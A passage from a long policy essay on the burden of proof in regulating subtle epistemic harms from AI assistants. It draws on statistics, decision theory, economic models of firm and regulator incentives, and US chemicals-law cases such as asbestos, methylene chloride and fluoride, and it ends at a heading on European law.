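Several companies contribute to any change in what a society knows. If five rival assistants each lower scores by 0.02 standard deviations, and the effects add up, the total is 0.1. Detecting the total effect takes 1,568 people per group, but detecting one company's share takes 39,200. A regulator might therefore be able to prove that AI assistants as a whole do harm, but not that any one company does.

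Researchers would also have to agree on what to measure. *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) found that most research on social media and young people's well-being relied on participants' estimates of their screen time. Those estimates are inaccurate and combine schoolwork, entertainment and conversation in one number.

Collective knowledge is even harder to define. A researcher could count the facts that people know or test whether they can spot a false claim, and AI might improve the first while weakening the second. Imprecise tests also need larger samples. If half the variation in scores is noise, the study needs twice as many people. Even a good new test would lack results from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and older surveys can fill that gap only where they asked the right questions.

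### Company data and money

AI companies have data on how people use their products that outsiders mostly cannot see. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) compare the situation with technology companies to a world where only oil companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate. They argue that a company can distort the evidence without faking any of it, by keeping unwelcome findings private, publishing favourable ones, and funding academics whose methods tend to suit it.

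A company can also choose how strong a result must be before it counts. Meta, which owns Facebook, published research on benefits to well-being that accepted a significance level of 10 per cent. A later collaboration between Meta and academics, on the 2020 US election, found a 2.6 per cent reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left Facebook. The result had a *p*-value of 0.015, which passes the usual 5 per cent test. After the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested, the *p*-value rose to 0.076, and they treated the result as not significant. Such corrections are good practice, because some differences will appear by chance when a study tests many outcomes, but Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues object to holding harms to a stricter standard than benefits.

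Independent researchers also have far less money. Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development of all kinds in 2024. US federal grants for studying misinformation and disinformation came to $267 million over four years, less than 1% of that amount.

Orben and Matias describe a cycle that keeps evidence scarce. Companies spend too little on safety research, and outside scientists lack the data and money to make up for it. Governments then lack the evidence to regulate, which gives companies even less reason to pay for research.

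Most of these examples come from social media, and the claim that companies suppress much of their research rests on a few leaks. Even a company with all the data may not know whether its product causes harm, because its logs miss much of what users later come to believe. To prove the product safe, the company would also have to collect evidence from outside it.

### What courts ask of causal evidence

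Even strong evidence about a population may not satisfy a court. Matias and Penney (2025), in *Science and Causality in Technology Litigation*, explain that scientists usually study general causation (whether a product harms people in a population). Courts often want proof of specific causation (that it harmed a particular person). Courts also ask what caused a past event, while experiments test what happens when someone makes a change. Judges often think about the seriousness of an effect in terms of dose, as toxicologists do, but a technology's effects need not increase as people use it more.

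The million users who lost the ability to recognise a crude fake illustrate the difference between general and specific causation. Without the assistant, 30 million of its users would have been unable to recognise one, and with it the number is about 31 million. The chance that the assistant made the difference for any one of those 31 million is only about 3 per cent. If each had to prove causation as "more likely than not", all of them would lose, including the million whom the assistant did affect. They would also have to identify the company responsible. *Performative Causation* (Smith-Drelich, 2020) explains that it is not enough to show that a party like the defendant could have caused the injury.

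American courts have rejected statistical evidence on similar grounds. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court held that racial patterns in death sentences could not prove discrimination in one man's case (Iyer, 2025, *Bridging the Gap Between Litigation and Science*).

Matias and Penney suggest that litigants combine both kinds of evidence, as environmental lawyers do, with one expert on the general pattern and another on the particular harm. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) recommends combining many people's claims and proving harm to the group. This could help with the 3 per cent problem, but somebody would still have to measure the effect on the group. A regulator that sets rules for a whole market has an easier task in this respect, because it may not need to identify a victim.

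Lawsuits against technology companies can succeed. *The Role Of Operational Data In Tech Platform Liability Suits* (Hinton, Javed and Sappenfield, 2026) reports jury awards against Meta and Google in March 2026 and notes a series of personal injury suits over platform safety and design. But plaintiffs in personal injury suits can point to a specific injury.

### Could the harm simply be small?

Weak results may also mean that there is little harm to find. Felton reports that critics make this argument against the claim that social media caused the decline in American teenagers' mental health. If social media were the main cause, they say, people who quit it in trials would improve much more than they do.

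Mansfield and colleagues cite a US National Academies report, which concluded that published research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescent health at the population level. In two of the meta-analyses they reviewed, effects shrank, or varied less, as study quality improved. Effects would shrink in this way if poor methods had created some of the apparent harm. Mansfield and colleagues also warn against basing policy on weak evidence. From 2011 to 2021, South Korea barred children under 16 from online games between midnight and 6 a.m., and research suggested that the law had no effect.

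Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues answer that the flaws in individual trials mostly push estimates towards zero, although they accept that some trials may exaggerate effects. Their argument is a good reason not to treat a null result as proof of safety, but it isn't evidence of harm. Anyone who uses it to dismiss every null result makes the claim of harm impossible to refute.

How much a null result rules out depends on the study. A trial with 392 people per group has a margin of error of 0.14 standard deviations. If it finds no difference, that is good evidence against a short-term effect of 0.2 on users but almost none against an effect of 0.02. It also doesn't show what happens to non-users or over several years. The case that the harm is small would be stronger if several kinds of study with different weaknesses, such as community trials, comparisons during outages and long-running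 surveys, all found little effect.

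## How do the costs of error bear on who should prove what?

When a study finds no harm but was too small to detect a plausible one, a legislature must still decide whether to restrict the product. It may restrict a harmless product, which is a false positive, or leave a harmful one unrestricted, which is a false negative. How much proof the law should demand, and from whom, depends partly on which mistake would be worse.

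### A threshold for restriction

Let *C* be what society loses by restricting a product that is in fact harmless, and *H* what it loses, after allowing for the product's benefits, by leaving a harmful one alone. If the probability of harm is *p*, restriction has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*C* and inaction has an expected loss of *pH*. Restriction is the better choice when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

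*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

The probability of harm needed to justify a restriction is 0.5 if missing a harm and restricting needlessly are equally bad, and 0.1 if missing a harm is nine times as bad.

Suppose that, before any study, experts put the probability that the AI assistant seriously weakens checking at 0.2. Researchers then run a study with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and 30 per cent power, and they find nothing. A harmful assistant would produce that result 70 per cent of the time and a harmless one 95 per cent of the time, so the probability of harm becomes

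(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.14 / 0.90 ≈ 0.16.

The probability of harm hardly changes, because the study would usually have produced a null result even if the assistant were harmful. With 80 per cent power, the same result would have lowered the probability to 0.05.

If *C* is $1 billion and *H* is $9 billion, leaving the assistant on sale has an expected loss of $1.4 billion and restricting it has an expected loss of $0.84 billion, so restriction is right. If *H* is also $1 billion, the expected loss from leaving it on sale falls to $0.16 billion and the expected loss from restricting it is unchanged, so restriction is wrong. A fixed burden of proof doesn't account for the size of *H*.

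| | *H* is nine times *C* | *H* equals *C* |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Better decision when *p* is 0.16 | Restrict | Leave on sale |
| Regulator must prove harm is more likely than not | On sale | On sale |
| Producer must prove harmlessness to 95 per cent | Off sale | Off sale |

The last row depends on the high standard. Under "more likely than not", the company would keep selling in both cases.

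In principle, a legislature could reach the better decision under either burden by matching the standard of proof to the costs of error. When *H* is nine times *C*, it could require the regulator to show a 0.1 probability of harm or the producer to show a 0.9 probability of harmlessness, which is the same test. The burden of persuasion would then matter mainly when there was too little evidence to defend any probability estimate.

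### How sure is sure enough?

Justice John Harlan reasoned the same way about criminal trials in *In re Winship* (1970), writing that the standard of proof should reflect the "comparative social disutility" of convicting the innocent and freeing the guilty. The legal scholar David Adelman, who quotes Harlan in *Harmonizing Methods of Scientific Inference With the Precautionary Principle* (2004), warns against confusing such a standard with statistical significance. A finding of harm at the 5 per cent level does not mean harm is 95 per cent likely. If the study of the assistant had found harm, the probability of harm would have risen only to 0.6, because two in five such findings would be false alarms.

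People also make the opposite mistake of treating a study that finds no significant hazard as evidence of safety. The European Environment Agency notes that scientists often call such a study "negative", and that the label may mislead readers in this way. Adelman proposes equivalence testing, which assumes that a product is harmful unless the data rule that out. A company would likewise have to rule out harm if producers bore the burden of proof.

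Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Richard Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists cannot avoid weighing the consequences of error. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists must decide how much evidence is enough to accept it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, they should require stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

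Critics answered that scientists can just report a probability and leave the decision to others. Rudner replied that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the figure is correct. He is right, but a scientist can report a wide range of probabilities and leave others to decide whether to ban anything.

The philosopher Heather Douglas (2000) gives a better reply in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. She shows that such judgements enter the data before anyone calculates a probability. Her main example is a 1978 study in which Dow Chemical toxicologists gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides of the rats' livers three times. At the middle dose, they counted tumours in 20 of 50 rats in 1978, 27 in 1980 and 9 in 1990. The paper industry had requested the 1990 review, and the team settled its disagreements by majority vote. Maine relaxed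 its dioxin rules after the new count. Pathologists will miss some cancers if they treat every borderline growth as harmless, and will raise false alarms if they treat them all as malignant.

Researchers studying the assistant would have to make similar choices, such as whether opening a source for two seconds counts as checking it. If a company bears the burden of production, it will also make many of those choices unless the law sets rules for them in advance.

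The environmental economist Talbot Page weighed the two errors for toxic chemicals in 1978. According to the National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, he thought many environmental risks combined modest benefits with potentially catastrophic harms. He argued that in such cases it could be right to treat a substance as hazardous when there was "at least a reasonable doubt" about its safety. The rule suits food colourings, for example, because people can easily do without them.

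The National Academies chapter adds that this kind of caution protects people only if a missed hazard would do far more harm than a false alarm, restrictions don't use up resources that would do more good elsewhere, and removing the product doesn't create serious new risks. Removing the whole assistant fits these conditions poorly, because the assistant may correct many false beliefs and people who lost it might turn to something worse. Removing a single feature can fit them much better. For example, users would probably lose little if a company stopped training its assistant to flatter them.

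Page also treated the choice as all or nothing, but most restrictions are a matter of degree. The first small reduction in a product's use usually costs much less than the last, because people give up its least valuable uses first. Suppose *C* and *H* are both $10 billion for a complete withdrawal of the assistant, so the threshold is one half. A duty to display sources might cost $0.5 billion if the assistant is harmless and save a net $4 billion if it is harmful. The threshold for that duty is 0.5 / 4.5, or about 0.11. If the probability that the assistant is harmful is 0.16, the duty is justified even though a complete withdrawal is not.

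### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

The formula treats the decision as final, but a legislature can also wait for better evidence. Suppose an assistant would bring net benefits of $1 billion a year for ten years if it is harmless, and net losses of the same size if it is harmful. The probability of harm is still 0.16, and a study would take a year to settle the question. Keeping the assistant off the market for that year has an expected cost of $0.84 billion in lost benefits.

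If the harm would stop as soon as the company withdrew the assistant, selling it during the study has an expected cost of only $0.16 billion, so sale should continue. But if a single year of sale would cause all ten years of losses, even if the company later withdrew the assistant, selling has an expected cost of $1.6 billion, so waiting is better. A one-year wait is then justified if the probability of harm is above 1 / (1 + 10), or about 0.09, even though a permanent restriction would need a probability above one half.

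Waiting is worthwhile only if people learn something from it. A study with 30 per cent power would detect the harm three times in ten, so waiting for it would prevent an expected loss of about $0.47 billion at a cost of $0.84 billion. This weakens the case for holding AI products back until researchers know more about their harms. For the smallest and slowest harms, researchers may be unable to gather enough evidence within any period that a legislature would accept.

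Some epistemic harms also look more reversible than others. In the experiment that compared AI with elite debaters, most of the AI's effect on opinion had disappeared within ten months. But an answer that a programmer never posted on Stack Overflow stays missing unless someone else writes it. Releasing an AI system to everyone also destroys evidence, because researchers then have no non-users to compare with users.

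A gradual release would let some people benefit while others remained, for a time, as a comparison group. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) cites Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) and Gans (2024), who found that society often does best to adopt a potentially harmful technology gradually.

### Who should investigate, and who would rather not know?

Figueroa and colleagues use a mathematical model to ask whether firms or regulators should look for harm. In the model, a firm divides a fixed budget between developing a product and investigating it. If it spends 30 per cent on investigation, it has a 30 per cent chance of learning exactly how harmful the product is, but development is more likely to fail. The regulator can investigate only after the product reaches the market, and it must spend more to have a better chance of success. Anything the firm or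 the regulator discovers becomes public.

The regulator can fine the firm only with proof of harm, but it may be able to ban the product without proof. It cares about consumers and ignores the firm's profits, while an impartial planner would count both. When the harm is unknown, the planner would allow the product if its expected harm did not exceed its total benefit to consumers and the firm. This is the threshold rule in another form.

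The planner would assign most of the investigating to whoever could do it with less effort and less disruption to other work. In aerospace, regulators can assess harm fairly easily and firms cannot spare the engineers, so the regulator should investigate. Figueroa and colleagues put digital platforms at the other extreme, because regulators find them hard to understand and investigating slows innovation little. An AI company likewise has the usage data and the engineers, but a public agency or university might be better placed to study effects that don't show up in the company's logs.

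Figueroa and colleagues also conclude that it is inefficient to leave all the investigating to the firm. If the firm finds nothing, the regulator should then always investigate, while the product stays on the market. This result depends on the simplifying assumption that the product earns no profit and does no harm during the regulator's investigation. When harm builds up over years of study, that assumption leaves out the main reason for making the producer wait. The result is also compatible with some approval systems, because an agency's review of a company's data counts as an investigation in the model.

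The most troubling result is that firms can have an incentive not to investigate harm. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, a firm that discovers harm is fined and a firm that discovers nothing keeps selling, so the firm does not look. If the regulator bans such products, the firm has a reason to investigate, since proof that the harm is tolerable would lift the ban. But in the model, the regulator investigates as much as it should only if fines take all of the firm's profit. The firm then gains nothing by learning the truth, so whenever the regulator's decisions are efficient, the firm does not investigate at all.

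A legislature can still induce firms to investigate harm if it accepts some bad decisions by the regulator. It can let the regulator impose bans without proof of harm and keep fines low enough that a firm still profits after revealing a moderate harm. This works only if the expected harm exceeds the benefit to consumers, and even then it may not be worthwhile. In a numerical example where the total benefit was 2 and consumers received half, inducing the firm to investigate was worthwhile at an expected harm of 1.65 but not at 1.49. According to an earlier draft of the paper (2025), where regulators find a technology hard to assess, the rules should share some features of premarket approval, and the regulator should be lenient with firms that reveal harm.

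Competition can make firms even less willing to investigate harm. In one example, a monopolist would spend 47.5 per cent of its budget on investigation, but two firms competing for the whole market would spend nothing if luck had little effect on who won. If luck mattered more, each firm would still spend less than the monopolist, but the chance that at least one of them discovered the harm could be higher than under monopoly.

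Two of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. The first is that firms cannot easily modify their products, but adding a single instruction greatly reduced GPT-4o's ability to promote conspiracy theories. A company that can fix a fault easily has more reason to look for it. The second is that every discovery becomes public, but real companies can investigate privately and keep quiet. The problem may therefore be partly secrecy rather than ignorance, and a law would need to require disclosure as well as research.

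There may also be more than one producer, since many firms build products on another company's AI model. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use a separate model to show that a weak safety standard for those firms alone can make the final product less safe. The original developer spends less on safety because it knows the other firms must make up the difference. Suitable standards for both avoid this problem. A duty to produce evidence could backfire similarly if it fell only on the firms building on the developer's AI model.

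### When the company knows more than the regulator

Putting the burden of proof on producers also has a weakness, because a company may seek approval for a product it knows to be bad. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, illustrate this with a $10 million drug trial that passes 5 per cent of ineffective drugs. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial, so it has no financial reason to do so. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company gains $40 million on average. If 20 ineffective drugs were tested for every effective one, and the trial passed 80 per cent of effective drugs, 56 per cent of the approved drugs would be ineffective.

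Bluffing is unprofitable when the chance of a wrongful pass, multiplied by the profit from approval, is less than the cost of the trial. Suppose an AI company could earn $10 billion from approval and a safety trial costs $20 million. The trial would deter bluffing only if a harmful assistant had less than a 0.2 per cent chance of passing, a far stricter limit than the usual 5 per cent.

Bates and colleagues propose tying the company's permitted profit to the strength of its evidence, so that nobody can expect to make money from a product they know is ineffective. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends this to evidence that arrives over time. If a drug is ineffective, the paper's measure of evidence has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, and at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200. After a $10 million trial,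 a regulator could permit $100 million of profit when the measure reaches 20 and another $1 billion when it reaches 200. A company with an ineffective drug could then expect at most $5 million from each stage, or $10 million in total, which only covers the cost of the trial.

This is a precise version of gradual release, but it relies on the product staying the same while the evidence accumulates, and AI companies replace their models every few months. It also deters only companies that know their product is bad, and a company may not know that its product is slowly affecting people's checking habits.

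The regulator must also avoid rejecting good products. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) shows how to choose a significance threshold that balances wrongful approvals against wrongful rejections, given how companies will respond to it. The paper checks its model against public data on drug approvals.

### Can anyone estimate the costs?

Nobody knows what a country would lose if its citizens checked 5 per cent fewer doubtful claims. Most of the missed errors would be trivial, but a few might lead someone to refuse a vaccine or change a close election. Guesses at *H* may be too high, because people tend to overreact to uncertain threats. *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks* (Viscusi, Huber and Bell, 2019) found that households overvalued uncertain risks from drinking water, such as traces of prescription drugs.

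The starting probability is no easier to defend. After the same null result from the study with 30 per cent power, someone who started at 0.05 would end at 0.04, and someone who started at 0.5 would end at 0.42. With a threshold of 0.1, they would still disagree about whether to restrict the assistant, so the formula cannot settle that question.

It can narrow the argument, though, because only the ratio of *H* to *C* matters. At a probability of 0.16, restriction is right if *H* is more than about 5.4 times *C*. Someone who cannot estimate either may still be confident that the ratio is well above or below that. The critical ratio was 4 at the original probability of 0.2, so the null result should change the minds only of people who put the ratio between 4 and 5.4.

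The case for better evidence is also less sensitive to the costs than the case for restriction. If the starting probability is again 0.2 and *H* equals *C*, a regulator without a study should leave the assistant on sale, with an expected loss of 0.2*C*. A study with 80 per cent power reduces the expected loss to 0.08*C*, because the regulator would miss only a fifth of harmful products and wrongly restrict 5 per cent of harmless ones. That study is worth up to 0.12*C*, whereas one with 30 per cent power is worth only 0.02*C*. If *H* is nine times *C*, the stronger study is worth 0.4*C* and the weaker one nothing, because the regulator should restrict the assistant whatever the weaker study found.

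On the more cautious of these figures, a $10 million study with 80 per cent power would pay for itself if each mistake cost more than about $83 million, or 28 cents for each of the assistant's 300 million users. A study that could detect a very small effect would cost far more, and the stakes would have to be proportionally higher to justify it. But a legislature can judge whether the stakes are high enough without knowing *C* or *H* exactly, and it can require the study without first deciding whether the assistant should be on sale.

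## What do American and European chemicals laws show about the two burdens?

Since 2007, the European Union has required companies to supply safety data on the chemicals they sell. The United States left most of that work to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which for forty years usually needed evidence that a chemical might be risky before it could order safety tests. Both systems cover many of the same substances, often from the same multinational companies, so they allow an unusually close comparison between a burden on the regulator and one that falls more on producers.

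### The American act of 1976

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let chemicals already on the market stay there. About 62,000 were on the market when EPA began its reviews in 1979. To restrict one, EPA had to show that it presented an "unreasonable risk", a test that at the time also considered the restriction's cost.

Before EPA could order a company to test a chemical, it had to show that existing data were insufficient. It also had to show either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that large amounts of it were reaching people or the environment. Each order required a formal rule, which took two to ten years according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A federal appeals court ruled in 1988 that a merely theoretical suspicion of risk was not enough. If nobody had studied a chemical, EPA had little evidence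 to support a stronger suspicion. GAO reported in 2005 that EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals.

Suppose an agency with these powers suspected that the AI assistant was weakening its users' checking habits. Much of the evidence would be in the company's own logs. The agency might instead rely on the number of people exposed, and 300 million users would presumably be enough. But writing the rule would take years, and the company would have replaced the model several times before the study began.

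In 1998, the EPA looked for public data on roughly 2,800 chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts above a million pounds a year. It found no results from any of the basic hazard tests for 43 per cent of them, and a full set of results for only 7 per cent.

The act treated new chemicals a little more strictly. A company had to notify EPA 90 days before starting production and hand over any data it had, but it did not have to run tests. GAO found that only about 15 per cent of these notices included health or safety test data. If EPA took no action within the 90 days, production could begin.

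### The asbestos ban

EPA's largest attempt to restrict an existing chemical was a 1989 rule that would have banned almost all asbestos products in stages. The agency had spent ten years on it. Proving a hazard was not the difficulty, because asbestos was already one of the best-documented causes of occupational cancer.

In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of the ban. The act told EPA to use the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection. The court read this to mean that EPA had to estimate the costs and benefits of each option, starting with the mildest, before it could choose a ban. It also faulted the agency for not examining the dangers of the materials that would replace asbestos.

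EPA had estimated that the whole rule would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on how it valued future benefits, and cost $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per life. But the cost per life varied widely by product. For asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings, the court calculated that saving about seven lives would cost $200 million to $300 million, and it did not believe Congress had intended that.

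The court had a reasonable point about those products, because a single ban can combine restrictions that are clearly worthwhile with others that are not. But EPA now had to estimate the costs and benefits of every milder alternative for every product. It could at least count deaths from asbestos, which a regulator of epistemic harm could not do.

EPA did not try to ban another existing chemical under this power until after Congress changed the law. According to GAO, EPA restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals, including asbestos, between 1976 and 2005.

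### What Congress changed in 2016

The 2016 amendments require EPA to decide whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors" (statute quoted by the Second Circuit in *Labor Council v. EPA*). If the chemical does, EPA must restrict it "to the extent necessary" to remove that risk. Congress deleted the "least burdensome" requirement, but EPA still considers costs and benefits when it chooses among restrictions.

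The amendments also required EPA to be evaluating at least 20 high-priority chemicals within three and a half years. EPA had three years to evaluate each chemical and had to replace each one it finished with another. Companies were then actively making or importing about 40,000 chemicals. At the minimum pace of 20 every three years, EPA would need 6,000 years to evaluate them all. Most may not need a full evaluation, but somebody has to know enough about each chemical to decide that.

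EPA can now order tests without a formal rule. If it needs the data for an evaluation, it can do so without first finding a risk. Courts can still overturn the orders. In a case brought by the Vinyl Institute, an industry group, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2024) vacated a test order because EPA had relied partly on material outside the public record. It held that such orders need "substantial evidence", meaning enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion. The court also refused to let the group add scientific information that it should have submitted earlier. EPA may therefore have to defend the duty to produce evidence in court before the tests have produced any.

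The change was greater for new chemicals. A company can no longer start production merely because 90 days have passed. EPA must first make a finding about the risk. If it lacks the information to do so, it must issue an order that limits or forbids production as far as safety requires, so a lack of data now counts against the producer. The reviews have become slow. GAO reported in 2023 that EPA had met the 90-day deadline less than a tenth of the time since 2017. EPA's approvals can also be challenged in court. *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that two campaign groups sued EPA in August 2026 over its approval of two new chemicals for making semiconductors. In that case, the groups have to persuade the court that EPA was wrong.

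For existing chemicals, EPA still bears the burden of persuasion, and companies can keep selling a chemical while the agency gathers evidence. The agency completed five restrictions under the new process in 2024, and opponents challenged all of them in court. *What to Expect Under TSCA in 2026*, a forecast by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, noted that no court had ruled on such a restriction in the nine and a half years since the amendments.

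### Methylene chloride

The first ruling, on 15 September 2026, concerned methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers and adhesives that can cause cancer and has killed workers and consumers. In 2020, EPA examined 53 uses and found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 (Bergeson 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*). It later replaced these findings with a single one for the whole chemical. Its 2024 rule banned 40 of the uses and put strict controls on the other 13.

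In *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, the Fifth Circuit vacated both EPA's methylene chloride rule and its finding of risk, and refused the Sierra Club's request for stricter rules. The main objections, according to Jones (2026) in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, were that EPA had to show an unreasonable risk for each use it restricted, not just for the chemical as a whole, and had to explain why its restrictions went as far as they did. The rule limited workers' exposure to 2 parts per million over eight hours, while the existing workplace limit was 25.

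EPA had also assumed that workers would not wear protective equipment. The court held that the evidence did not support this assumption and that it conflicted with workplace safety standards. In practice, only some workers wear the equipment, and it is hard to know how many. A regulator that bears the burden of persuasion loses if it cannot find out. If the producers had borne that burden, they would have had to show that the workers using their product were protected.

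Congress had removed the "least burdensome" requirement that defeated the asbestos ban, but the court read the words "to the extent necessary" as a limit. The judges may well be right that the text requires a close fit between each risk and each restriction, but the ruling means EPA must again prove its case one use at a time. Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, also emphasises that the act requires substantial evidence, a stricter test than usual for agency decisions. Hitchcock (2026), in *Court's methylene chloride decision leaves public health in danger*, a post for the campaign group Toxic-Free Future, objects that EPA must now start again after 12 years of work.

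The case also shows that a regulator may stop trying to meet its burden. After a change of government, EPA told the court in May 2025 that it would no longer defend two of the legal positions behind the rule, as Bloomberg Law reported in *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025). A company that must prove its product safe in order to sell it has a steadier reason than a regulator to make its case.

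EPA also needs substantial evidence to leave a risk unregulated. In 2026, the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, sent back a rule on the flame retardant decaBDE because the agency had not justified leaving some exposures unregulated, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Directs EPA to Consider Whether DecaBDE Rule Should Extend*. EPA must meet the same standard of proof whether or not it regulates, but the default when it fails is no regulation. The restrictions on methylene chloride ended when EPA lost, and the decaBDE exposures stay unregulated while EPA reconsiders.

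Other courts may disagree with the Fifth Circuit about findings for a whole chemical. In the *TCE amicus brief* (2026), several states defend EPA's rule on trichloroethylene, another solvent, arguing that it properly addresses the risk from the chemical "as a whole". EPA has moved the other way. According to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026), it proposed procedures that would let it leave some uses and exposures out of an evaluation. Members of Congress also circulated draft bills to amend the act in 2026. Their wording could matter a lot, since in East Fork a few words about the extent of a restriction decided what EPA had to prove.

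### Fluoride and a small loss of IQ

The fluoride case is the closest parallel in chemicals law to a diffuse epistemic harm. It concerned a possible loss of about one IQ point per child, which no parent would notice, in a country where most people drink fluoridated water. Asbestos and methylene chloride, by contrast, cause illnesses that doctors can diagnose.

American water suppliers add fluoride to protect teeth, and the recommended level is 0.7 milligrams per litre. In November 2016, campaign groups and individuals petitioned EPA under the amended act to ban the practice, arguing that fluoride harms brain development. EPA refused in February 2017, and they sued. Courts defer to the agency to some degree in most challenges, but in this kind of case the judge decides the question afresh. The petitioners must show that an unreasonable risk is more likely than not, a standard called preponderance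 of the evidence.

In September 2024, Judge Edward Chen of the federal trial court in northern California ruled for the plaintiffs in *Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, holding that fluoridation at 0.7 milligrams per litre poses an unreasonable risk of reducing children's IQ. He ordered EPA to respond but left it free to choose how, from a warning label to a ban.

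The ruling relied on two calculations. The first used a pooled analysis of studies that measured fluoride in pregnant women's urine and later tested their children's IQ. The analysis associated each additional 0.28 milligrams per litre with a loss of one IQ point. The median urinary level for pregnant women in the United States was 0.8, almost three times as much. EPA objected that urine reflects fluoride from every source, including tea and toothpaste. The judge replied that the act allows a regulator to consider total exposure, much of which comes from drinking water.

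The second calculation did not depend on the pooled analysis. The National Toxicology Program, a federal body, had reviewed 72 studies in humans and concluded that fluoride is associated with lower IQ at 1.5 milligrams per litre or more. To be cautious about the evidence, the judge assumed that harm begins only at 4 milligrams per litre. EPA normally requires a tenfold margin between a harmful level and people's exposure, because some people are more sensitive than others. Dividing 4 by 10 gives a safe level of 0.4, which is below the 0.7 in American water.

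Because of this safety margin, the petitioners had to show only that exposure was too close to a harmful level, not that 0.7 milligrams per litre lowers anyone's IQ. A judge who thought there was only a 30 per cent chance of actual harm at that level could still have ruled for them. Chen wrote that his finding "does not conclude with certainty" that fluoridated water is injurious. A legislature can therefore make a harm easier to regulate by changing what someone must prove, without lowering the standard of proof.

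The same method might work for some effects of AI. Suppose experiments showed that people who used an AI assistant for five hours a day checked fewer claims. With a tenfold margin, a regulator could treat more than half an hour a day as a risk without waiting for a study of ordinary users. But this works only if the effect grows with use, and Matias and Penney warn that a technology's effects don't necessarily grow that way.

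*Decision in EPA Case*, published by the pro-fluoridation campaign I Like My Teeth, raises a serious objection to the ruling. The toxicology review's conclusions applied only above 1.5 milligrams per litre, and the National Academies had warned against using the review to draw conclusions about the levels typical of fluoridated water. The judge did not claim that the review showed harm at those levels, but he used the margin to extend its findings to lower levels. Whether that was sensible depends on how likely harm is at low doses and how much dental protection people would lose. The act excludes the loss of dental protection from consideration until EPA chooses a response.

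The evidence kept changing during the case. Chen held a seven-day trial in June 2020 and then paused the proceedings for a year and a half to wait for new studies and the final toxicology review. When the pause ended, both sides asked him to decide the case using the evidence from the first trial. He declined and held a second trial in 2024.

The delay is scientifically understandable, because one more good study can change the conclusion when an effect is very small. A loss of one IQ point is about 0.067 standard deviations, and a simple comparison of two groups would need about 3,500 children in each to detect it with 80 per cent power.

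In *Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that the judge had taken over a case that belonged to the parties. In American courts, the parties choose the evidence and the judge decides on what they present. On 21 May 2026, the court vacated his ruling and told him to decide again "based solely on the first trial record". He must therefore ignore the final toxicology review, which appeared in August 2024, after the first trial.

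The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether fluoridation is a risk. Bergeson & Campbell note that EPA appealed on legal grounds and did not ask for a review of the scientific findings. A harm to a whole population also creates a problem of standing, the requirement that a plaintiff have suffered an injury that the court could remedy. Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water* explains EPA's argument that the only plaintiff who could establish standing lives where the water naturally contains more fluoride than the judge considered safe. If so, a ban on adding fluoride might not help her. Chen must now consider that argument as well.

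In August 2026, the petitioners asked the Supreme Court to extend their deadline for seeking its review to 19 October. Food & Water Watch's *Application for an Extension of Time to File a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) explains that they had also asked the Ninth Circuit to clarify what evidence on standing the judge may consider.

Ten years after the petition, the federal courts have reached no lasting decision, and federal law has allowed fluoridation throughout. Carrying the burden of proof was also expensive. In December 2025, the petitioners asked for $9.5 million in legal fees, according to Law360's *Food & Water Watch, Inc. et al v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The Ninth Circuit has since vacated the favorable ruling on which they based that request.

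Legislatures moved faster because they didn't have to meet a burden of proof. Utah and Florida banned fluoridation in 2025, while lawmakers in Maine, New Hampshire, Montana and North Dakota rejected bans. The EPA also began a new scientific review under its separate powers over drinking water, well before one was due in 2030. An agency can revise such a review as studies appear, but the Ninth Circuit has now made it harder for a trial judge to take new studies into account.

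Fluoride was an easier case than AI would be in several ways. Researchers could measure each mother's exposure and had an established test for the outcome, and fluoride, unlike an AI assistant, does not change.

### "No data, no market" in Europe

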